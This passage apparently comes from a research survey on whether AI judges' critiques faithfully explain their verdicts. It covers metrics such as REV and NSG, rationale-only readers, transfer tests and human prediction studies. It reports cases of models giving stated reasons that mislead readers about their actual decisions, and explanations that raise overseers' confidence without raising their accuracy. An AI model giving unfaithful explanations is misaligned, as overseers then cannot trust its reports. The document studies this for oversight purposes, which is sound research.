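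On the yes-or-no questions, RORA scored the facts that people supplied at 0.115, the same facts with the answer added at 0.119, and the bare answer at 0.038. Without the steps that handle leakage, the bare answer scored 0.673 and the facts scored 0.121.

These results are encouraging, though the researchers built the leaks themselves and made some blatant. Judges' critiques would probably be a harder test. A small model trained on thousands of critiques could easily learn that an answer described as containing an "error" tends to lose. RORA would then treat "error" as leakage, even when the error was the reason the judge gave.

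### Measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, keep the verdict in view and measure what the rationale adds to it. They first construct a vacuous rationale $b$ that combines the question and the answer in one sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one reader, $g'$, to predict the answer from $b$, and another, $g$, to predict it from $b$ together with the real rationale $r$. In the notation used for judges, the score for one item is

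$$\text{REV} = \log g(v \mid r, b) - \log g'(v \mid b).$$

A positive score means the rationale adds information supporting the verdict. Zero means it adds no information beyond the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means it lowers the probability the reader assigns to the verdict. For example, if that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$, using natural logarithms.

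A score based on probabilities is more sensitive than one based on whether the prediction is right. Chen and colleagues applied several metrics to 250 explanations written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The item-level LAS score was zero for 56% of them. A zero leaves it unclear whether the explanation supports the answer, since the reader may have known the answer without it. REV's sign agreed with people about whether an explanation supported the answer in 80% of cases. REV also gives positive scores to informative explanations of wrong answers, which the researchers list as a limitation but which is an advantage when testing a judge. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) later used REV on rationales for rewriting negative thoughts.

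The weakness is in the baseline. A probability cannot exceed 1, so $\log g(v \mid r, b)$ cannot exceed 0, and therefore

$$\text{REV} \le -\log g'(v \mid b).$$

If the vacuous sentence already lets the reader predict the verdict with probability 0.99, no rationale can score above 0.01. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that REV requires a vacuous sentence that doesn't completely determine the answer. The mushroom sentence leaves some doubt about which of its words is the answer, but the natural equivalent for a pairwise judge, "B is the better answer to the question about bread", states the verdict outright. Vacuous sentences that give away the answer may also partly explain why human explanations scored only 0.08 on REV for sentence pairs, compared with 0.79 for one set of common-sense questions, though Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to formulaic explanations.

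REV doesn't reliably penalise leakage either. In the yes-or-no experiment, the bare answer scored 0.147 and the human-supplied facts scored −0.038. The vacuous sentences scored close to zero, as intended, but a bare answer such as "The answer is True" signalled the answer more clearly than the vacuous sentence did, so it counted as new information.

### Withholding the explanation at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by giving the reader explanations only for the past decisions it studies, not for the new ones it has to predict. The score is how much better the reader predicts than one that studied the same past decisions without explanations.

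They tried this on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with highlighted words as the explanations. As a check, they included trick highlights, which marked the first tenth of the words for a positive review and the next tenth for a negative one. A reader who could see those highlights at test time would always be right. Under the new procedure, the trick highlights lowered one reader's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, while highlights based on the model's attention weights raised it to 93.9%.

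In a version for judges, the reader would study judged pairs with their critiques and then predict verdicts on new pairs. The critiques couldn't leak those verdicts because they were written about other pairs. But the procedure needs many examples, and people may not be able to learn from the number they can realistically study. When 30 crowdworkers tried the film-review task, those who had seen random highlights scored highest on average, at 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for two real methods. None of the differences was statistically significant.

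### Testing whether the verdict and rationale are associated

Wiegreffe and colleagues instead used readers to test whether a model's answers and explanations come from related processes. Their models generated both in a single output. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if it is connected to the answer, and they devised two tests for that connection.

For the first, which they call robustness equivalence, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. They recorded how many answers changed and how much the explanations' value to a reader fell, measured by the gain over the case-only condition. If noise degraded the answers but not the explanations, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly linked. In one common-sense dataset, both were stable at low noise and collapsed at about the same noise level.

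In the second test, feature importance agreement, the researchers first found the input words that most influenced the answer. They removed the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model and checked whether this hurt its explanations more than removing random words did. They also did the reverse, removing the words that most influenced the explanation and measuring the effect on the answers. The T5 models passed on all three datasets.

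Wiegreffe and colleagues say these properties are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Sia and colleagues object that a generator might do well on the robustness test just because its explanation changes whenever its label does, even if the explanation is unfaithful. The hidden-decision judge would pass for a similar reason, since noise that disrupts its internal decision should disrupt both the critique and the verdict.

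Sia and colleagues propose changing the case according to the explanation's logic and querying the original model again. If a model explained its answer about a barking dog by saying that a dog is an animal, it should give the same answer when "animal" replaces "dog". No reader has to predict the answer, so it doesn't matter if the explanation gives it away. But the method needs explanations with a clear logical form, which even people often failed to provide. When annotators labelled cases rewritten from human explanations, their majority label differed from the one the logic implied in 13% to 47% of cases, depending on the original label. The researchers attribute most of these mismatches to poor explanations.

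## Experiments in which the reader sees only the rationale

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues ran the rationale-only test on twelve judges, with both a small language model and people as readers. The benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. English has 1,242 pairs, and each of the other languages has between 86 and 200. For every pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice.

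The annotators' choices determine which of a judge's verdicts count as wrong, and their written reasons are used to test how well a reader can infer a verdict from reasons written by people. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a colleague then reviewed the label, so some of the "wrong" verdicts are probably reasonable disagreements.

The judges wrote a sentence or two on each criterion before giving their verdict. Their rationales averaged 33 words when the prompt covered all five criteria at once and 65 words when it covered a single criterion.

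### A small model as the reader

The automatic reader was a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that one implies the other. Mikhailov and colleagues gave it a rationale and three possible conclusions: A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. The most probable conclusion counts as the implied verdict, even when its probability is low.

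They then calculated how often the implied verdict matched the judge's actual one, separately for verdicts of A, B and tie, and averaged the three rates. This removes the advantage of always giving the most common verdict. For example, annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, but a reader that always answered "tie" would score only 33.3%.

The inference model scored 82.7% on the annotators' own rationales, so a judge that scores 80% is doing about as well as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.9%, which shows that the human figure isn't a strict ceiling. The other judges scored below the human figure, with GPT-5 at 77.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.9% and Llama-3.1-8B last at 60.1%.

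These scores leave out Yoruba, where the inference model could hardly tell A from B. It inferred a preference for A from all 13 human rationales that called B the best in every respect.

### People as readers

To check the inference model, the researchers read 465 rationales themselves in English, Norwegian and Urdu, with two readers per language. Judges had written 390 of them, and the other 75 were human-written controls. The readers saw neither the instruction nor the answers, and chose between A, B, tie and "Can't tell". They correctly inferred the annotator's verdict for 99% of the controls. When both readers labelled the same judge rationale, they agreed 92% of the time.

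The inference model agreed with these readers on only 72% of the judges' rationales. The table shows how the model and the readers did when the judge's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The figures are plain percentages, not averages over the three classes.

| Result | People | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the judge's verdict when it was right | 85% | 79% |
| Recovered the judge's verdict when it was wrong | 87% | 70% |
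| Named the correct verdict when the judge was wrong | 2% | 14% |

The human readers found that about one in fifty rationales for a wrong verdict supports the right one. The inference model's figure was about one in seven, and the readers answered "Can't tell" for most of the remaining 11%. An experimenter who had only the model's results might think that software could catch a useful share of the judge's mistakes by looking for such mismatches.

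The inference model's errors also make it hard to compare judges. Its answers matched people's on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, though each figure is based on 24 to 39 rationales. Gemini's lead over Qwen in the main results, 86.9% to 73.0%, may therefore be partly due to how easily the inference model could interpret each judge's prose.

An experimenter who wants to rank judges should therefore check the reader on rationales from each judge, not only on human-written ones. The inference model recovered the annotators' verdicts 81% to 87% of the time in these three languages, but it was much less accurate on the judges' rationales.

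One compromise would be to accept the inference model's reading when its highest probability is at least 0.5 and have people read the rest. The model agreed with people 84% of the time when it met this threshold and 61% of the time otherwise. But only 44% of the judges' rationales met it, so people would still have to read more than half.

The human check is limited because its readers co-wrote the paper and read a small part of the benchmark. All twelve judges are also at least a generation old. The newest, which include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are 2025 models. The researchers used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 to help build the interface for the human check, but did not test it as a judge. The scores also show no clear trend to extrapolate to newer models. The three smallest models scored lowest, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the older Llama-3.3-70B.

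### What masking removed

To check for leakage, Mikhailov and colleagues repeated the automatic test with parts of the text removed. They first deleted only explicit verdict labels, such as "Evaluation: B", which changed very few rationales and hardly affected the scores. They then deleted every sentence that contained a word of preference or equality, such as "better", "preferred", "equally" or "tie".

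After this heavier masking, the rationales for wrong verdicts implied the judge's own verdict 59.0% of the time and the correct one 22.5% of the time. Before masking, the figures for the same rationales were 64.4% and 18.7%. A reader guessing at random would score 33.3% on both measures. The inference model was therefore using something other than the deleted sentences.

That makes the crudest form of leakage an unlikely explanation for the main result. Other leakage is still possible, because the mask leaves in sentences such as "Response B is more natural", which restates the verdict when the criterion is naturalness.

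The average also understates how far the reader's score fell on the rationales that the mask changed. The mask changed 28.3% of all rationales, and the researchers dropped the 6.5% that it left nearly empty, so slightly under a quarter of the remaining rationales had lost any text. Over all the remaining rationales, for right and wrong verdicts together, the score fell from 70.7% to 64.3%. Unchanged rationales give unchanged results, so the whole fall must come from that quarter, where it amounts to about 25 to 30 points. This estimate is rough because the score is averaged over classes, but preference words evidently mattered a great deal in the rationales that had them.

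The inference model causes part of that loss. In one comparison of two answers about the selling points of a survey tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B. Masking removed the rationale's opening sentence, which called B better, but left a complaint that A confuses general benefits with real selling points. A person would probably still infer B, but the inference model gave all three conclusions a probability near zero and narrowly selected A. The annotator had also chosen A, so this failure counted as recovering the correct verdict. Some of the rise from 18.7% to 22.5% may be noise of this kind.

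People did not read the masked rationales. They were much better than the inference model at reading the full text, so the natural next experiment would be to test them on the masked text.

### Checkers that already know the verdict

In a less demanding test, a checker sees the rationale and the verdict together and decides whether they agree. Jin and Chen (2026) used this test in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* on five models that judged whether a program met a written requirement. They used over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Two of their prompts required a Yes or No and then an explanation. GPT-4o read each answer with its explanation and labelled the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions not to consider whether the program was correct.

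GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own output, 98 in Llama-3.1-8B's, 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 158 in Mistral Small 3.1's. Jin and Chen report these counts without overall rates. Each model judged more than 1,400 programs under two prompts, giving over 2,800 verdicts, so contradictions followed about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and between 5% and 6% of Mistral's. The rates per explanation could be higher, because one prompt asked for an explanation only after a No.

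In 93% of the cases where GPT-4o contradicted itself, it rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini usually did the reverse, accepting a program and then listing faults in it (88% of its contradictions).

This is a weaker test than the one in *PRIMEAPE* because the checker knows which verdict the explanation should support. Suppose the whole explanation is that a loop "has an unusual stopping condition". A reader who hasn't seen the verdict would have to answer "Can't tell", but a checker who knows the verdict was No can take the remark as a complaint and call the two consistent. Contradiction rates can therefore be low even if many of the explanations wouldn't let a reader predict the verdict. GPT-4o also checked its own explanations, and it had the fewest contradictions of these four models.

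An explanation can pass this test and still identify the wrong fault. Jin and Chen looked at buggy programs that the models had correctly rejected. The explanations correctly described the symptom, such as a wrong output, at least 91% of the time for every model and benchmark, but they identified the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. In one case, a function for counting digits stopped its loop at the wrong value. The model's explanation correctly said that the output would be wrong, but attributed this to missing logic.

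Asking the models for an explanation changed their verdicts, even though they gave the verdict first. On one of the three sets of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 58.5% when it also asked for an explanation afterwards. The explanation did not exist when the model gave its verdict, so the request must have caused the difference. Comparisons of verdicts with and without a rationale need to account for this effect.

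In an older experiment, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs of its own judgments, labelling each as good or bad only by whether it chose the right answer. GPT-4o then rated the judge's rationales at five stages of training. As the judge's choices became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with those choices. Ye and colleagues suspect that consistency fell because the training labels depended only on the choice.

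One of their examples is a word problem about soldiers building a 2,000-metre line, where the right answer is 475 metres a day and one response gives 700. The judge chose the correct response, but in its rationale it called the other one "straightforward and accurate". GPT-4o gave this rationale the lowest rating for consistency. GPT-4o also had access to the judge's choice, so the ratings have the same weakness as Jin and Chen's. The result is still worth checking on current generative reward models, since developers often train those on the correctness of their verdicts too.

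### Calculating a verdict from the critique's claims

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, replaced the reader with a calculation. Their method, DeCert, scores critiques so that developers can train judges to write better ones. One of its three components, the decision-support score, measures how firmly the critique's claims lead to the judge's verdict. The judge writes its critique in a fixed format, with observations about each answer and a winner for each criterion. The calculation then has four steps:

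1. A program splits the critique into separate claims and assigns each to a criterion, such as correctness or clarity, without adding anything.
2. A verifier checks the claims against the question and the answers.
3. For each criterion $k$, the verified comparisons determine an interval $[L_k, U_k]$ on a scale from −1 (B is better) to +1 (A is better). A supported tie gives exactly 0. If the critique establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval is the whole range from −1 to +1.
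4. Each criterion has a fixed weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The score is based on the least support that the verdict could have, given the intervals.

With $v = +1$ for a verdict of A and $v = -1$ for B, the least support and the score are

$$B(v) = \min_{d_k \in [L_k, U_k]} \; v \sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad S = \frac{1 + B(v)}{2}.$$

Suppose a judge compares two answers about why bread rises and chooses B. In its critique, the judge points out that A wrongly calls yeast a mineral, that both answers address the question, and that B is more complete, but it doesn't mention clarity. The table uses the weights that Sun and colleagues set for general questions.

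| Criterion | Weight | Interval | Least support for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Instruction following | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | −1 to +1 | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 |

The score is $(1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70$. Because the total is positive, B would win even if A turned out to be much clearer. If the judge had written the same critique and then chosen A, the least support would be −0.70 and the score would be 0.15.

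The sentence "so B is better" doesn't address any specific criterion, so it leaves every interval at full width. A critique containing only that sentence would score 0. The method therefore resists the most obvious leakage without deleting any words. However, the judge still names a winner for each criterion, so leakage can still occur at that level.

The calculation is stricter than a reader in another way, because the verifier sees the question and the answers and can reject false claims. It also uses weights that the researchers chose. A judge might give clarity far more weight than the formula does, in which case its verdict could follow reasonably from its critique and the critique could still score badly. The prompt allows the judge to leave out a criterion on which the answers don't differ, but the formula treats the omission as possible evidence against the verdict. In the example,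 saying that the answers were equally clear would have raised the score from 0.70 to 0.775.

The other two components are soundness, which measures whether the claims and the inferences between them are valid, and coverage, which measures how many of the important differences between the answers the critique mentions. DeCert multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

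Sun and colleagues tested the scores by making five kinds of edit to 2,000 judgments. Three kinds introduced a flaw, and the researchers counted the flaw as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the evidence with invented details | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Remove key issues that supported the verdict | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
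| Reverse the verdict and keep the critique | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The other two kinds of edit were meant to be harmless. One added a real advantage of the losing answer, and the other added true but irrelevant details. The combined score stayed within the allowed margin for 83.5% of the first kind and 79.5% of the second, so it gave a false alarm for about one harmless edit in five or six.

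The combined score had the most trouble detecting critiques that missed key issues. Such a critique can still consist of true statements that lead to the stated verdict. A reader who never sees the answers would have the same trouble, because the text doesn't show what the judge left out.

The decision-support score was very good at detecting a reversed verdict, which is the kind of mismatch a rationale-only reader looks for. It was much worse at detecting invented evidence. By the score's definition, if the verifier rejects an invented observation, the interval that depends on it should widen and the score should fall, but this happened less than a fifth of the time. The score seems to depend more on the winners named in the critique than on the evidence for them.

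One of the paper's own examples supports the same conclusion. The question is how many hours light takes to travel a certain distance. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while answer B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two critiques choose A, but one of them calls B's five minutes factually correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation. Both critiques received a decision-support score of 1.000, but that one scored 0.232 for soundness and the other scored 0.944.

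### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

When a reader can recover the verdict from a rationale, the two are coherent, meaning that the rationale supports the verdict. In the human check of *PRIMEAPE*, people recovered 84.7% of the judge's correct verdicts and 86.6% of its wrong ones. Learning that a verdict is recoverable therefore multiplies the odds that it is correct by $84.7/86.6 \approx 0.98$, which is practically no change.

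A checker can find the mistakes only by comparing the rationale's content with something outside it. Mikhailov and colleagues used the inference model to estimate how much of the annotators' reasoning the judges' rationales covered. Average coverage was 36% to 39% for right verdicts and 21% to 23% for wrong ones, depending on the prompt. They did not check this measure against human readers, but unlike recoverability, it distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones.

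Coherence also doesn't show what caused the verdict. Sun and colleagues altered one answer so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the judge's critique changed with it. For a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, training with DeCert raised the share of critiques that adapted from 64.5% to 88.9%. This is good evidence that the answers influence the critique, but it isn't evidence that the critique influences the verdict, since the hidden-decision judge's critiques would adapt too. Sun and colleagues say that their analyses do not establish whether the rationales reflect how the judge decides.

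Comparing average performance with and without rationales doesn't settle the matter either. In *PRIMEAPE*, asking for rationales raised a measure of agreement with the annotators by 1.4 points when judges considered all five criteria together, and lowered it by 1.5 points when they considered them one at a time. The averages could be this stable even if many individual verdicts changed in opposite directions.

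On the same benchmark, the order of the answers also affected verdicts, and a rationale that predicts the verdict could miss this cause, as the bread critique missed length. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order, Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first both times in 45.7% of comparisons, though they didn't request rationales in those runs.

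## Experiments in which the reader sees the case or predicts new verdicts

The readers in *PRIMEAPE* saw only a rationale. In transfer tests readers also see the case, and in new-case tests they predict what the model will do with a different case. Most of the experiments below used models that answer questions or sort cases into two categories, but two used judges.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

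Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, ran a transfer test on five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. To limit leakage, they had OpenAI's o4-mini remove any statement of the answer from one model's working. They then pasted that working where a second model would have written its own, and had the second model answer.

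One experiment used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value, and 100 problems in which the model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and must infer the instruction that connects them. On the medical problems, the models agreed with each other 25% of the time at baseline and 66% of the time when they worked from the same written reasoning. On the instruction problems, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The 62% figure came from reasoning that several models wrote together, with some proposing candidates for each sentence and another choosing the one it found least surprising.

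These scores measure agreement between any two models that read the same working, including pairs in which neither model wrote it. They show how strongly a text influences its readers. To test a judge, an experimenter would want to know how often readers agreed with the judge that wrote the critique.

Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. When the models shared working on the medical problems, their average accuracy was at most 40%. Two models cannot agree on the right answer more often than they are right, so at least 26 of the 66 points must be agreement on wrong answers. A weak model's working could also lower a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 45% of the medical problems right with no working and 24% with working from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

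Agreement can also rise without the text becoming more helpful. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems with reinforcement learning, agreement among the five models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated the written reasoning from four set-ups for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood it. They tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement between models, but four set-ups are too few to establish a correlation. The researchers never predicted an answer, because many lacked the medical knowledge the problems require, so their ratings measure plausibility.

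### Why a rationale can help with another model's answers

A second model may reach the first model's answer because the rationale contains information about the problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In its experiment, a model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage and explained its answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. The experiment covered 1,204 pairs of questions and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

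Step-by-step reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points. When GPT-5-mini used the same reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a model other than the one being predicted. The comparison is rough because some models may be easier to predict than others.

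One of their examples shows how this can happen. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the model's reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the reasoning, which included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The reasoning gave GPT-5-mini a fact about the passage that would have helped it predict the answer of any model that read carefully.

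A judge's critique can work the same way. If the first judge writes that answer A calls yeast a mineral, a second judge who reads the critique will probably reject A too, even if the first judge rejected A for being short.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing cases in which the judge's verdict is unusual. If other judges prefer A but switch to the first judge's choice, B, after reading its critique, they are less likely to have switched because they understood the answers better. The critique might still have persuaded them with reasons that played no part in the original verdict, as the agreement on wrong medical answers suggests.

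### Predicting answers to new questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced the procedure that most later tests of written explanations on new cases adapt. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and another language model then writes related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. The researchers measure precision, the share of these implied answers that the original model actually gives.

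In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

To check that the score could detect bad explanations, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The raters agreed with each other moderately well, but the correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using such ratings to measure faithfulness.

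The study also ran a new-case test on judges. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a post and two replies, chose the more helpful reply and explained the choice. GPT-4 then made the reader's predictions, because crowdworkers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance on this task. Precision was 85–86% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 91–93% for GPT-4's.

The test that produced these impressive figures was probably too easy. Under the prompt, each new case had to have an outcome that one could confidently guess from the explanation. In one example from the prompts, a user asks how to add blueberries to a pound cake. One reply explains how to coat the berries in flour, and the other comes from someone who only wants to follow the thread. The stated reason is that the first reply "provides more specific instructions". A new case built from this reason would compare a specific reply with a vague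 one, and almost any judge would choose the specific one.

The researchers did not measure how well GPT-4 predicted the choices without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The new cases also weren't designed to separate the stated reason from other causes. For example, specific replies are often longer, so a judge that cited specificity but chose by length would still have scored well.

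### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline. The predictor, which is another language model, sees the original case, the answer that the tested model gave and a new case. It predicts the tested model's answer to the new case once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

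$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed a third of its errors, and NSG is $0.10/0.30 \approx 0.33$. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions less accurate. The score is unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95% on 100 cases, one more correct prediction raises it by 0.2.

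The cases came from seven data sets, including records of heart patients, employees who might leave their jobs and people with high or low incomes. Each case required a yes-or-no decision. The new case was another record from the same data that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. The researchers argue that language models often generate unrealistic or irrelevant new cases, and that changing only one feature at a time misses how features combine.

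They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 such pairs and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations therefore removed about a third of the predictors' errors, after subtracting the errors they introduced.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers sampled repeated answers and estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The explanations reached about 35% for both, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

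NSG also varied widely between kinds of case. It was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading about 6% to 15% of the explanations.

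### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

These gains could come from information about the task, as in the transfer experiments. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original case, and used only predictors from outside both families. If models have information about their own decisions that outside models lack, their own explanations should improve predictions more than the replacements do.

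| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's | Reported difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of this knowledge might come from reading their own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models do no hidden reasoning and still had an advantage.

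The differences are small compared with the totals. Explanations from another model family produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from any capable model that agreed with the answer. Reporting only the first column for a judge would greatly overstate how much its critiques reveal about that judge in particular.

Even the remaining few points need not come from knowledge of the decision being explained. Suppose training has made a judge both reward citations and write about them. Its explanations will often mention citations, and a reader who infers that the judge favors them will predict its next verdict better than a reader of someone else's critique, even if citations made no difference to the first verdict. The explanation would show a general tendency, which is useful to know, but it would not accurately explain that verdict.

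A different experiment found no such advantage. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model to predict both itself and the other, using equally large data sets. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The experiment used two small models trained to make yes-or-no predictions, so the result does not directly contradict the table, but it is a reason to treat a gap of two to four points cautiously.

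### When explanations gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether explanations help a reader predict behaviour in ordinary chatbot conversations. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an investigator model flag unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

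In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made that mistake in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

For each edit, the reader saw the conversation and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects in between.

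The paper's main negative result is that none of the tools that read a model's internal activations improved the predictions. An appendix reports a similar result for written explanations. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained why they had behaved as they did, and five readers, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with those explanations than without them.

The researchers then trained both models to write better explanations, using the investigator's findings as examples. The new explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones worse at predicting. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models proposed specific experiments with great confidence and were often wrong about the results. A strong reader could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing these explanations could hurt its predictions more.

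Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain why these results differ from the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. This is plausible because a patient's record has a short, fixed list of features and the new record changes one or two of them, so an explanation that discusses the main features will usually have some bearing on the change. A long conversation has no such list, so an explanation can be true and still have nothing to do with the edit that the reader is asked about.

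The choice of cases probably matters too. The conversations were ones in which a model had done something unexpected, whereas the patient records were ordinary. Both results would follow if models explain ordinary decisions fairly well and strange ones badly. Weak models are a less likely cause, because Qwen3-32B did well on the records and Qwen3.5-397B is a much larger relative. Strong readers having little left to learn can't fully account for the results, because the original explanations didn't help the weak readers either.

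One of the strange cases closely resembles a known fault of AI judges, whose verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference, just as a reader of a judge's critique would not expect the order of the answers to affect the verdict.

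Many of a judge's verdicts are more like the patient records, with two options and a few familiar criteria. But an overseer is most likely to read a judge's critiques closely when a verdict seems odd, such as when the judge prefers an answer with an obvious mistake, and those verdicts are more like the flagged conversations. A judge's critiques might therefore achieve a good average NSG and still be of little use for the odd verdicts, where an overseer needs them most.

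### People's predictions

Almost all of these predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave 28 people the same kind of task. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted it again after being shown GPT-4's explanation.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from considering each question a second time. But if explanations make people much more confident and hardly more accurate, an overseer who reads them could easily end up worse off.

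The participants also wrote down how they reached their predictions. They did best when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. The explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that GPT-4 hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one person read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

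Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and an explanation may have made them more willing to try. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, compared with 76% for people. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time. Experimenters who want to know whether a judge's critiques help human overseers should therefore test them on people, at least for a sample of cases.

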